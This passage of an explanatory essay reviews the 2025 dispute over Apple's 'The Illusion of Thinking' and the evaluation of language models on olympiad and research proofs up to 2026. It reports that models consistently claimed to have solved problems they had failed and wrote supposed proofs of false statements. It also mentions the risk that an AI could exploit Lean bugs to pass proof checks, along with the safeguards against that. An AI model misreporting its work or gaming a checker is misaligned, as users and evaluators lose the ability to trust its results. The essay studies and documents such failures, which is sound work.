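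These limits were known before 2025. According to Efimova, Luca Pacioli noticed in the early 16th century that four or five couples need a boat that holds three people. In 1998 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, covered the case of six pairs in a list of variations on Missionaries and Cannibals, a related puzzle in which the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries. *LLM+AL* (2025) quotes his entry for a boat that carries three: "Five missionaries and cannibals can cross, but not six." Efimova proved that a solution to either puzzle can be turned into a solution to the other, so the same limit holds for actors and agents.

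In *Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem*, Spahn and Zeilberger (2022) found that a two-person boat is enough if the missionaries outnumber the cannibals by a sufficient margin, so the size of the group is not what makes these puzzles hard.

### The puzzles Apple set

In the first version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues wrote that they used a boat for two with two or three pairs and a boat for three with any larger number, which made every puzzle with six or more pairs impossible. Their appendix was less clear. It described the boat for three as typical for "larger puzzles (N ≤ 5)", so whoever wrote that may have known about the limit. The team probably did not use a bigger boat for six or more pairs, because they dropped those puzzles in a later correction and would have had no reason to do so if the puzzles could be solved.

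No list of moves for these puzzles could pass the marking program, which also could not give credit for the reply that no solution exists. The answers that the team discarded for their format may have included such replies.

Lawsen raised the objection in June 2025, in the comment written mostly by Claude Opus. The contribution note credits Lawsen, not the model, with noticing the mistake. A day later, Lawrence Chan (2025) made the same point in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. Lawsen thanks Chan for comments, so the two were in touch. The Decoder dismissed the satirical comment as full of errors. But Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, pointed out that it described real problems with the Apple paper, including this one, and anyone can check the mathematics regardless of who wrote it or why.

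Lawsen went further and wrote that models had scored zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems". The comment gives no example of a model recognizing one. Apple's prompt asked how the group should cross, which implies that a solution exists. Some answers may have pointed out the impossibility, but nobody outside Apple can tell how many without the transcripts.

In the November 2025 revision, the Apple team limited the River Crossing analysis to fewer than six pairs. It argued that its finding stands because the models had already failed at three pairs, which is solvable.

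### What is left after the correction

The defence is sound within its limits. Three pairs can cross in 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at this while solving 31-move Tower of Hanoi puzzles almost perfectly. Early illegal moves on the impossible puzzles also still count as mistakes. A complete answer for six pairs has to break a rule somewhere, but a model can keep making legal moves indefinitely, so nothing forces an illegal one on the fourth or fifth crossing.

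A reasoning trace in the appendix also complicates the critics' case, because it shows the model failing a solvable puzzle with only two pairs. The model rejected several good moves after wrongly recording that an actor's agent had left the bank. It then settled on a solution whose third move leaves an actor with a rival agent, and called that solution perfect. The prompt had included a correct two-pair solution as an example of the format, so the model could have copied it.

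That example also weakens the experiment, because a model that succeeds with two pairs may only be copying it. Excluding that size and the impossible ones leaves puzzles with three, four and five pairs, which don't form a scale of difficulty. The boat's capacity changes between three pairs and four, and the shortest solutions take 11, 9 and 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues wrote that the number of moves in River Crossing grows almost in line with the number of pairs. This is wrong for the solvable puzzles and can't apply to the impossible ones, which have no solution to count moves in.

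The River Crossing results therefore can't support the paper's claim that accuracy holds up on small puzzles, then declines and collapses as the puzzles grow, although they can show that particular models failed at particular puzzles. They also can't support the finding that models reason less on the largest puzzles, because giving up early is a good decision when a puzzle has no solution.

### The replication with solvable puzzles

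Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, who also repeated the Tower of Hanoi experiment, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution. They made small changes to Apple's prompts and tested between 2 and 100 pairs with boats that held two, three or four people, running each combination ten times. The table shows their results alongside the boat sizes Apple used.

| Pairs | Boat in Apple's study | Shortest solution | Gemini 2.5 Pro in the replication |
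|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 moves | little difficulty |
| 3 | 2 | 11 moves | little difficulty |
| 4 | 3 | 9 moves | among the two hardest |
| 5 | 3 | 11 moves | lowest success rate |
| 6 or more | 3 | none | tested with a boat for four, little difficulty |

Gemini reliably solved the 100-pair puzzle, although the solution takes nearly 200 moves. The replication's abstract describes this as "over 100 agent pairs", but the largest puzzle tested had 100.

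The result is less impressive than it sounds, because with a boat for four the same exchange of pairs works every time. The model had to keep its place in a long list of moves, but it didn't have to search for a solution and had very little to track about who was where. In the same study it failed at Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks, which takes 255 moves. That failure is more likely due to having to track an arrangement that changes with every move than to length alone, since the two lists of moves are similarly long.

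The two studies got different results with three pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed in one, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble in the other, with the same boat and nearly the same prompt. The difference is probably mostly due to the models, but nobody ran both under identical conditions, so the prompt may also have contributed.

Shojaee and colleagues suspected that Claude failed because the web has few examples with more than two pairs. This is hard to believe, because the classic form of the puzzle has had three pairs for more than a thousand years. The version with actors and agents may be rarer, and a model trained on the classic puzzle might not identify the two as the same. Rarity could also help explain why Gemini had much more trouble with four pairs and a three-person boat than with three pairs and a two-person boat, even though the four-pair version takes fewer moves. Dellibarda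 Varela and colleagues prefer to explain the difficulty by the small number of solutions.

Their discussion also contains a mistake: it says that puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three have a broader range of solutions, which makes a valid path easier to find. These puzzles have no solution, and the same researchers had criticised Apple for using them. They did not test any, so their results are unaffected.

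### Did the mistake refute the conclusion?

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues write that the River Crossing failures "hinge upon testing unsolvable configurations". This is true for six or more pairs, which have no solution, but false for three pairs, where Claude failed a solvable puzzle. Gemini's success in their own experiment doesn't change Claude's result.

Gemini's success does weaken the general claim by Shojaee and colleagues that current reasoning models have fundamental limitations. It is hard to call a limit fundamental when one such model reaches it at three pairs and another does not. Gemini had its own threshold at four or five pairs, but it solved far larger puzzles with a bigger boat, so puzzle size does not explain that threshold. This counts against the argument, which the Apple team could make in reply, that a better model only moves the point of failure.

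The argument against the paper's conclusion therefore comes from testing a different model on solvable puzzles. The impossible puzzles don't change the fact that the model the Apple team tested failed at three pairs, or that this failure is weak support for a general conclusion.

### Was it a reason to trust the paper less?

Chan argued that a team that sets an impossible problem in one of its four test environments has not thought very carefully about them. Chan had also rerun the Tower of Hanoi test and found that with 9 or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the list of moves was too long, give the correct algorithm, and then give a wrong answer without working through it. Chan had found an ordinary explanation for the collapse in performance in both puzzles examined, and expected similar problems in the other two but did not check them.

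The mistake was also easy to avoid. With six pairs, the twelve people and the boat can each be on either bank, which makes 2^13, or 8,192, arrangements. A computer can search all of them almost instantly, and the Apple team had already programmed the rules so it could mark the answers. The team also cited earlier research on Missionaries and Cannibals. A score of zero at every size from six pairs up should have prompted someone to ask whether the puzzle could be solved. Counting the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that were too long to write out, two of the four environments contained tasks that no model could have passed.

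In the team's defence, it published its rules, prompts and boat sizes in enough detail for outsiders to find the mistake within days, and it corrected the paper. Its critics made similar mistakes. Lawsen withdrew a calculation about output length, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues misdescribed the impossible puzzles in a paper about them. Dismissing every study with one such mistake would rule out nearly all the work in this debate. Chan called the Apple paper no worse than the usual standard in machine learning, and blamed the team less than the people who had hyped its paper.

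Both sides have a point, but the mistake matters more for some results than for others. It matters little for Tower of Hanoi, because another team using another model found failures at about the same number of disks. It matters more where readers must rely on the Apple team's own account, as with the number of answers it discarded or the results for Checker Jumping and Blocks World, which Chan did not check. Claude's failure at three pairs, which the team now relies on for its argument, is closer to these unverified results, because the replication used a different model and that model passed.

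## How the press and rival commentators received The Illusion of Thinking

Apple's researchers released *The Illusion of Thinking* in early June 2025. Within days Ruben Hassid wrote on X that Apple "just proved" that reasoning models don't reason and only memorise patterns. The post had 12 million views by the time Zvi Mowshowitz collected the first reactions in the AI newsletter post *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*. Hassid also wrote that the models had never seen the puzzles before and had an unlimited budget. Both claims are wrong, since Tower of Hanoi is a textbook puzzle and the models' answers had a length limit.

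Shojaee and colleagues were more careful. They raised pattern matching as a question in their introduction but did not claim to have answered it. They concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning" and warned that their puzzles cover only a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

### Newspapers and technology sites

Much of the coverage claimed more than the paper did, though less than Hassid did. MacRumors' *Apple Research Questions AI Reasoning Models Just Days Before WWDC* (2025) presented the question about pattern matching as the main finding. In Futurism, Tangermann's *Apple Researchers Just Released a Damning Paper* reported that the team had accused the industry of "grossly overstating" the ability of its top models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini, neither of which the team tested. Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry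 stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025) lists o1 among the models tested, which is also wrong. The mistake probably comes from the paper's first paragraph, where Shojaee and colleagues name o1, o3 and a Gemini model as examples of reasoning models.

This mattered because one of the early objections was that Apple had left out the best models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reaction Mowshowitz reprints, bet that o3 or o4-mini would come close to solving most of the puzzles short enough to write out. Anyone who had read the Futurism article would have thought that Apple had already tried o3. (Gemini 2.5 Pro later failed at about 8 disks in the replication by Dellibarda Varela's team, which counts somewhat against the bet.)

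Two major newspapers took the sceptical side. In one of them, the Wall Street Journal, technology columnist Christopher Mims wrote that the researchers had found little evidence of reasoning "anywhere close to the level their makers claim". Mind Matters quotes the passage with approval. But the makers' claims were mostly about maths, science and programming. Of these, the Apple study tested only maths, in a brief comparison on benchmarks, and the reasoning models did better than the standard ones on the AIME.

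The Guardian ran an essay by Gary Marcus under a headline about AIs that "break down over puzzles a child can do". The models could solve a small Tower of Hanoi, as a child with real disks can. They failed when they had to write out 255 moves without a mistake, a task that no children were given.

Some reports kept closer to the evidence. In Ars Technica's *New Apple study challenges whether AI models truly “reason” through problems*, Edwards (2025) described the results as "consistent with pattern-matching", which leaves other explanations open, but wrongly called the puzzles novel. 9to5Mac's *Apple’s LLM study draws an important distinction about reasoning models* described the study as worth reading but said the idea of it toppling the whole industry was far from true.

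Kevin Bryan, an economist whose comments Mowshowitz also reprints, thought the research team was good and blamed the media for the interpretation. Mowshowitz blamed the paper because he thought the misleading interpretation was already in its abstract. Both were partly right. The abstract doesn't mention pattern matching, and nobody at Apple wrote that the study proved anything about reasoning in general. But the headlines were predictable after the team put "illusion" in the title and questioned the models' "true reasoning capabilities" in the abstract.

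### Marcus and the argument from unfamiliar problems

Marcus's essay, which Communications of the ACM republished, was probably the most influential sceptical reading. Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise well within the range of their training data and badly outside it, and took the Apple results as further confirmation. He based this judgement on the models' failure at a puzzle that a conventional program had solved in 1957, and on their failure to improve when the team supplied the algorithm.

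Iman Mirzadeh, who co-led The Illusion of Thinking, wrote in a message to Gary Marcus that the team was arguing that the models' process is not logical or intelligent, "based on what we observe from their thoughts". Mirzadeh said the team was not claiming that people have no limits.

The study does not provide enough evidence to conclude that the models failed because the puzzles were unlike their training data. The Apple team acknowledged, when discussing why some puzzles were harder for the models than others, that it did not know what was in that data. Marcus also calls the failure embarrassing because code for solving Tower of Hanoi is widely available online, which makes the puzzle an odd example of unfamiliar material. A list of 255 moves may be unfamiliar even to a model that knows the puzzle well, but a longer list also gives the model more chances to make a mistake, and the study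 could not separate the two effects.

Marcus thought the paper also supported Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who has spent years testing whether language models can plan. Kambhampati has found that the reasoning a model writes down does not always match what it does, and that a trace can look correct and still end in a wrong answer. He also warns against calling such text "thinking". If the written reasoning is a poor guide to what happens inside a model, then the "thoughts" analyzed in The Illusion of Thinking tell us little about how the models reached their answers. The failures in the final lists of moves are unaffected, because a program checked those directly.

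Marcus credits Kambhampati with being perhaps the first to show that o1 had the kind of problem Apple documents. Shojaee and colleagues cite a closely related study from Kambhampati's group for a different but compatible finding, that o1 models were much better than earlier ones. In a message to Marcus, Kambhampati judged the new results less harshly than Marcus did. He wrote that the models' failure to learn any single algorithm reliably was "not a complete deal killer", and that he thought of them as learning to approximate an algorithm over longer and longer stretches.

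### The seven replies

More than 150,000 people read Marcus's first essay. A few days later, he answered objections in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. His best answer concerns the limits on how much text the models can output. He conceded that the Apple team should have dealt with these limits, but argued, as the team itself did in November, that the models already failed on puzzles well within them.

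Marcus answered the objection that bigger models might do better by saying that nobody can know in advance which model is big enough for which task, so users would have to test everything. This is a fair practical worry, because users who see a model do well on the Tower of Hanoi with 6 disks can't tell from that result that it will fail with 8.

Marcus's answer to the objection about programs is less satisfying. Critics had said that the models could solve the puzzles by writing code, and Marcus counted this as a victory for systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods such as code and logic. This is consistent with his long-standing support for such hybrids, but it means that he can cite both failure without code and success with it as support for his position. The result is therefore not evidence for his view over the view that the model understood the puzzle and chose a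 sensible tool.

Colin Fraser wrote a post that Mowshowitz calls a clean version of the sceptical case. Fraser argued that anyone who can reliably carry out a sequence of logical steps can solve Tower of Hanoi, so a model that can't solve it can't carry out a sequence of logical steps. But he left "reliably" out of his conclusion. The argument shows only that the models cannot reliably carry out long sequences, which few of the critics denied.

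Marcus answered seven objections, but none of them concerned the River Crossing puzzles that had no solution. That was the only objection the Apple team later conceded in full.

### Chan and the critics of the test

On 11 June, Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an essay after rerunning part of the experiment. The Decoder presents the essay as the nuanced alternative to the sceptics' reading. Chan considered the answer format the decisive feature of the method. The models had to write out every move themselves, although they could instantly explain the puzzle and write a program to solve it. Chan thought the models showed good judgement when they wrote less on the largest puzzles, because the task was hopeless.

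Chan also rejected the idea that a model must either truly reason or merely memorise. People catch a ball using a rule of thumb learned from experience, without solving equations, and this still counts as catching. By this account, a model generalises when its learned shortcuts work on new problems, and the interesting question is how different those problems can be. Chan wanted anyone who claims a fundamental limit to explain why further research won't remove it, since many earlier claims of this kind about neural networks had not lasted.

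Chan argued that people should judge the whole system, including its code interpreter. That is a reasonable objection to the paper's conclusion, but it is not a reason to dismiss the finding, because whether a model can follow a procedure unaided is also worth asking. Colin Cornaby joked that the models did very well "if you remove the reasoning from the reasoning test", a remark that Michael Tsai (2025) collected on a blog about Apple software.

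One of Chan's footnotes contains some of the best evidence for the sceptics. Models seemed to do much better on River Crossing with three pairs when the prompt called them jealous husbands and wives, or missionaries and cannibals, instead of actors and agents. Claude sometimes gave the right answer even when its written reasoning had not reached one, which suggested to Chan that it was recalling a solution. Chan gave no figures, but changing the names without changing the puzzle is close to the test in GSM-Symbolic. This finding received far less attention than the collapse at 8 disks.

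Other critics focused less on the experiment's method. Tech Brew quoted Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, who thought people were vastly overstating the conclusions and compared the excitement to earlier signs of an AI collapse that came to nothing. The failure of previous warnings is a reason to be cautious about a new one, but it isn't evidence about whether this experiment was sound.

### Willison and Goedecke

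The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the paper had received far more attention than it deserved. His short post, *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, links to Marcus's piece of the same title. Willison attributed the attention to the Apple paper's title, which appealed to people who already believed that language models were overhyped junk. The puzzles looked to him like one more set of trick questions. He cared about whether the models were useful, and he thought they were, especially with tools. Marcus replied that usefulness was no reason to leave claims of imminent human-level AI unchallenged.

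Willison admitted to only skimming the paper, and he described the models as running out of output tokens, which is true only of the very largest puzzles. But his judgement hardly depends on that explanation, because someone who wants to know whether a model helps with programming can ignore Tower of Hanoi whatever caused the models to fail.

In *The illusion of “The Illusion of Thinking”*, Sean Goedecke does not believe that language models are on the path to superintelligence but still disliked the paper, a combination that was rare in this debate. Goedecke's main objection was to the choice of puzzles, because he did not think that Tower of Hanoi and similar puzzles were a useful example of reasoning.

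### A joke that passed for a rebuttal

The most widely shared reply to Apple was a comment that Alex Lawsen had Claude Opus write as a joke. Lawsen, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds research on AI risks, listed the model as first author under the name "C. Opus", with Anthropic as its employer. Sukhareva observed in *On Illusion of Thinking* that within days people were reposting the comment across social media as a complete refutation of Apple.

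Lawsen then published an account, which Kellogg quotes. A researcher in the field had told Lawsen that reviewers regularly receive conference submissions of about this quality, and what Lawsen had meant as obvious satire was "indistinguishable from what many people are aiming to pass off as legit". Lawsen wrote of realising at that point that "I'd messed up" and, in a line The Decoder quotes, called going viral "kind of scary".

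Marcus compared the affair to the physicist Alan Sokal's 1996 hoax, in which a cultural studies journal printed an article of deliberate nonsense. Unlike Sokal, who set out to embarrass the editors, Lawsen had expected readers to get the joke.

The abstract of *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, states that the Tower of Hanoi tests "systematically exceed" the output limits at the points where models failed. Marcus had already shown that this is false, and in a later abstract Lawsen wrote only that the tests "risk exceeding" the limits. However, the comment's objection about the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles was correct.

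The mistaken reports outlived the confession by months:

- On 13 June, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Did Apple researchers overstate “The Illusion of Thinking” in reasoning models* (2025) credited the comment to Lawsen and to "C. Opus" of Anthropic, though the writer suspected that this might be the model.
- On 16 June, when Kellogg was already quoting Lawsen's admission, the technology site Fudzilla reported the comment as a serious demolition of Apple's work.
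- On 25 July, Tsai's blog attributed it to Anthropic and Open Philanthropy.
- On 20 November, Hongsup Shin published the Austin ML Journal Club's discussion of the Apple paper, which described the comment as the work of Anthropic researchers.

A colleague at Anthropic told Shin about the mistake, and on 26 November Shin added a correction to the top of the page. Shin apologised for not checking the source and left the original discussion in place as a record. Shin also wrote that the satire worked because it expressed concerns that many researchers share, and that the club's own criticisms of Apple remain valid without it.

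Most of them do, including the club's complaint that the team never published an analysis of the models' reasoning when they gave up. But Shin also writes in the post that River Crossing is NP-hard, meaning it belongs to a class of problems with no known fast way to solve them, and offers this as a reason for the models' trouble. The joke comment contains the same claim without a source. The claim is wrong for Apple's version of the puzzle, because the pairs are interchangeable, and even with 100 of them a computer has fewer than 360,000 essentially different positions to search. Shin may have found the claim elsewhere, but it was still in the post after the correction.

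Readers who dismissed the comment because it was a joke also dismissed its sound objection about River Crossing. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus called it pathetic that people were still circulating the comment and considered its main claim answered. The claim about output length had been answered, but Marcus did not mention River Crossing. Nor did Shin, who identified the comment's "one legitimate methodological concern" as the difference between a model that can't continue and one that stops when it could continue.

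### Apple's interests and the critics' employers

Apple had a commercial reason to like the result. Tech Brew noted that the company had no flagship model to compete with those of OpenAI and Google. Apple also released the paper just before its annual developer conference, where journalists expected little news about AI. Fudzilla mocked Apple for lacking a working AI product. One of Marcus's readers had seen people argue that Apple wrote the paper to reduce the hype because it was behind, and called this almost a conspiracy theory. A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter wrote a comic scene in which Apple's executives, with no new Siri to show, decide to publish a study instead.

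The timing has a more ordinary explanation. NeurIPS closed its submissions on 15 May 2025, and the paper's reference list cites a web page about the AIME as accessed that day. Machine-learning researchers often post a preprint soon after they submit, and the team had released GSM-Symbolic within days of the ICLR deadline the previous autumn. Apple also had mixed interests. It had offered ChatGPT through Siri since December 2024, so it had something to lose if its customers decided that the models were useless.

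Another reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter, who reads many machine-learning papers, thought outsiders had misunderstood what a company's name on a preprint means. The reader said that large companies publish dozens of speculative papers by small teams each month, that these need not reflect what the company believes, and that this one was probably an intern's project. Others used the intern's role as an argument against the paper, which infuriated Marcus. He replied that the first author, Parshin Shojaee, was a third-year doctoral student with a good publication record, and that four of the six authors had doctorates, including Samy Bengio, a distinguished researcher and the brother of Yoshua Bengio. Marcus added that the quality of the work is what really matters, which is the only one of his points that answers the complaint.

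Commentators on both sides had interests in the dispute. Claude, one of the models Apple had tested, wrote most of a comment defending reasoning models. Lawsen's and Chan's employers both work on the assumption that AI may soon become very powerful, which the Apple paper seemed to put in doubt. Marcus had been predicting results like Apple's for 27 years and was "thrilled" that people were paying attention.

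These interests can explain why people read the paper as they did, but the main arguments don't depend on them. Khan and colleagues work for Pfizer, which sells no language models, and they made much the same complaint as Chan about the ban on tools. Dellibarda Varela's team received some of its funding from Google's charitable arm and still reported a Google model's failures.

The commentators who examined the experiment closely, such as Chan, hardly mentioned Apple's motives. Suspicion appeared mostly in jokes, comment threads and the tone of some news reports. It would be more warranted where outsiders must take the team's word, as with the answers it discarded for their format, but the people who accused Apple of sour grapes did not mention this.

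### What peer review settled

Both Apple papers passed review at leading conferences after the public argument had started. ICLR accepted GSM-Symbolic in early 2025. That year it also published a critique by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov in a reviewed track for blog posts, which argued that most of the paper's individual results were not statistically significant. The two decisions are consistent because reviewers decide whether work deserves an audience and do not have to rule on who is right.

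NeurIPS reviewed *The Illusion of Thinking* in the summer of 2025, when the objections were already circulating. It was hard to judge any one paper carefully because submissions had grown from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. The program committee chairs report these figures in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) and discuss how the growth affects the consistency of decisions.

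The revised paper is better than the preprint and in places more cautious. The June preprint reported that the reasoning models reached "complete collapse (zero accuracy)" while operating well below their output limits. The revision reports "collapse (near-zero accuracy)" and describes the models as "mostly" operating below those limits. It also removes the unsolvable puzzles, which outsiders had found without conference review.

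Shojaee and colleagues kept their main conclusion. The revised paper still contains the sentence about fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning, which Tech Brew quoted in June, and the abstract on Apple's research site still describes a "complete accuracy collapse." Acceptance shows that the reviewers thought the experiments worth publishing. It does not strengthen Marcus's explanation based on unfamiliar data or weaken Chan's objection to the answer format.

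## Olympiad proofs and a finding that newer models overtook

In March 2025, three months before Apple released *The Illusion of Thinking*, *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reported that leading reasoning models could hardly write a correct proof. The best of the six models tested averaged less than 5% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for the country's strongest high-school students. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, overlapped with the MathArena team, whose retest had supported o1's high AIME score. They accepted such scores but disputed what people took them to show.

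Fourteen months later, the same group reported a score of 98% on the next year's USAMO.

### Why a right answer is not a proof

An AIME answer is a whole number, and the marker looks at nothing else. The USAMO sets six problems over two days and asks for a full written proof of each. Problem 5 of the 2025 paper shows the difference. It asks which positive whole numbers k make this expression a whole number for every positive whole number n:

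[C(n,0)^k + C(n,1)^k + … + C(n,n)^k] / (n + 1)

Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. When n is 2, the expression is (1 + 2^k + 1)/3, which gives 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6 for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Odd values of k always fail, because 2^k then leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the numerator leaves a remainder of 1. From here it is easy to guess, correctly, that every even k works, and that answer would earn full marks on a test that checks only final answers. The hard part is proving that even values work for every n, which can't be done by checking a few small cases.

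Four of the six models scored zero on this problem, and the other two averaged 0.2 points out of 7. QwQ, an open model, found that all even numbers satisfy the condition but still gave 2 as the answer. Petrov and colleagues blame its training. Developers often train reasoning models on problems with one answer that a program can check, and ask for that answer in a box. This seems to be why QwQ gave a single number.

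### Marking 144 proofs

The team gave the models the problems within hours of their release, which makes contamination very unlikely. Each model tried each problem four times. In the prompt, the team warned the models that human judges would mark the work and told them not to skip steps.

The four judges had all competed for their country at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stage of selection for it. Two judges independently marked each problem out of 7 points, for a maximum total of 42. The judges saw the finished proofs without the models' names or preliminary reasoning. The team also asked two of the models to mark the same proofs, and gave them the marking scheme and a correct solution. The table shows the average total from each kind of judge.

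| Model | Human judges (of 42) | Claude 3.7 as judge | o3-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 | 14.9 | 19.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8 | 14.1 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 |

The human judges gave none of the 144 proofs full marks. At the time, o3-mini led the contests that require only a final number, with scores close to those of the best human competitors, but it came last on these proofs. Its rank means little, since about one point separated first from last. The team wanted to show how far the model fell, from the top of the final-answer contests to almost nothing on proofs.

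The judges recorded the first mistake in each failed proof, most often flawed logic. Claude 3.7, for example, showed that something held in one case and then used it as if it held in all of them. In many proofs, models called a crucial step trivial and didn't prove it, a habit of o3-mini in particular. On problem 3, a game between Alice and Bob, most models argued that Bob wins, although Alice has a winning strategy. Models also tended to try the same wrong approach on all four attempts. Their algebra and arithmetic were generally good, though R1's were less so. The failures therefore can't be put down to arithmetic slips in correctly set-up calculations, a defence that had worked for some models in the GSM-Symbolic dispute.

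Every model also consistently claimed to have solved the problems. Human contestants usually know when they haven't.

### The marking scheme, the token limit and the choice of models

The USAMO doesn't publish solutions or a marking scheme, so the team wrote its own, starting from solutions on a popular problem-solving forum. Another panel might have given more partial credit. Marking whole proofs takes judgement, even for professionals. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes paid experts who spent two days on AI proofs of research-level problems and accepted those with minor, easily patched flaws. Some answers were borderline. But the scores in *Proof or Bluff?* are too low for differences in marking to matter much. If the judges had given R1 three times as many points, it would still have scored only 14%.

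The length limit is open to stronger criticism. The first version of the paper lists a cap of 32,000 tokens for four of the six models, while a later version lists 64,000. Olympiad proofs can require long reasoning, so the lower cap may have reduced those four models' scores. It can't explain the results of o1-pro and o3-mini, which ran at OpenAI's highest reasoning setting and did no better.

The choice of models went out of date faster than any other part of the study. The team added five newer ones, including o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the best of the eleven averaged around 30%. The judges did not mark the newer models' answers fully anonymously, which could have raised or lowered their scores. On the geometry problem, 9 of the 44 attempts were now correct, all by long algebraic calculation with no geometric insight. Petrov and colleagues found this worrying because such methods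 rarely work on harder problems and explain little. But a correct calculation is still a proof, and the judges counted these as proofs.

The paper acknowledges that six problems are too few to rank models with similar scores. They are easily enough to distinguish a score of 5% from 30%, or 30% from 98%.

### Gold medals and a perfect score

The IMO also has six problems worth 7 points each. In July 2025, less than four months after the first version of *Proof or Bluff?*, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of the 42 points. *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (Express Tribune, 2025) reports that both solved five of the six problems with general-purpose reasoning models. That is a gold-medal score, which about 8% of contestants reach, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal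 standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said its graders found Google's solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow" (Dawn, 2025). In March, judges had found some models' proofs close to unreadable.

Five human contestants still beat both systems in 2025 with perfect scores. A year later, models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, also earned perfect scores, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well.

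OpenAI's GPT-5.5 achieved the 98% on the 2026 USAMO, a result reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), in which the MathArena group describes its expanded set of tests. The average score across those tests rose from 45% to 84% in a year. A panel of language models did the first round of marking on the USAMO, which is a concern given the table above, but the researchers then checked every solution by hand. They also admit that they have sometimes underestimated models because of poor settings, and say that evaluators should look for such errors almost as an adversary would.

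One of the 2025 complaints still holds. When the group gave models false statements based on recent research papers, the models frequently produced supposed proofs of them. In May 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks* reported that models could not yet reliably solve hard research problems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Newer models overtook this finding within months, and the most famous Lean proof by an AI model came out that November.

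### Wrong, or right about older models

The later scores don't show that the results in *Proof or Bluff?* were wrong, because they come from other models, not from a fair repeat of the test on the same ones. If anything, they suggest its test was sound. Under the same marking scheme, the best average rose from under 5% to about 30% when better models arrived. The test could therefore register success, unlike Apple's River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which no model could have solved.

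The paper's general conclusion, that "current" models were inadequate for rigorous proof, was fair in March 2025 but no longer true of the best systems by July. It also suggested that existing training methods might not be enough to teach detailed logical precision. The medals show that the obstacle was short-lived, but they don't settle whether existing methods were enough to overcome it, because the companies have published too little about how they trained the winning systems.

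Results from other models can more easily undermine Apple's claim about fundamental barriers, as Gemini's success at River Crossing showed. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI goes further in Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, where he calls the Apple results "wrong" and attributes them to a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models. His second claim undercuts the first, because if a training quirk made the old models fail, then Apple measured those models correctly and misread the cause.

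### Research mathematics in 2026

In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, an 80-year-old question of Paul Erdős's about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. By September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had signed a declaration against how AI companies were treating their subject. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, published it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Even in this declaration, the signatories start by granting that the models can solve major open problems in many fields.

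On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the conjecture in 1859. In its simplest form, it says that the number of primes up to n differs from a known estimate by not much more than the square root of n. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean.

The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of formal mathematics, and it already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. The certificate rests on four checks:

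- Mathlib's statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
- Alpöge's code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- Two independent tools found that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement, with no altered definitions.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The last check addresses a concern that Aaronson (2026) raised in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* on the day of the release. Lean has had bugs that let people prove 0 = 1, and an AI could exploit one. But two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept false proofs. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. The main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

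Lean checks only the code, not any written proof that accompanies it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper from October showing that OpenAI's Lean proof for another famous problem, on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, does not match the written proof supplied with it. Alpöge released no written proof, so no such comparison was possible.

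### Shortcuts in coloured grids

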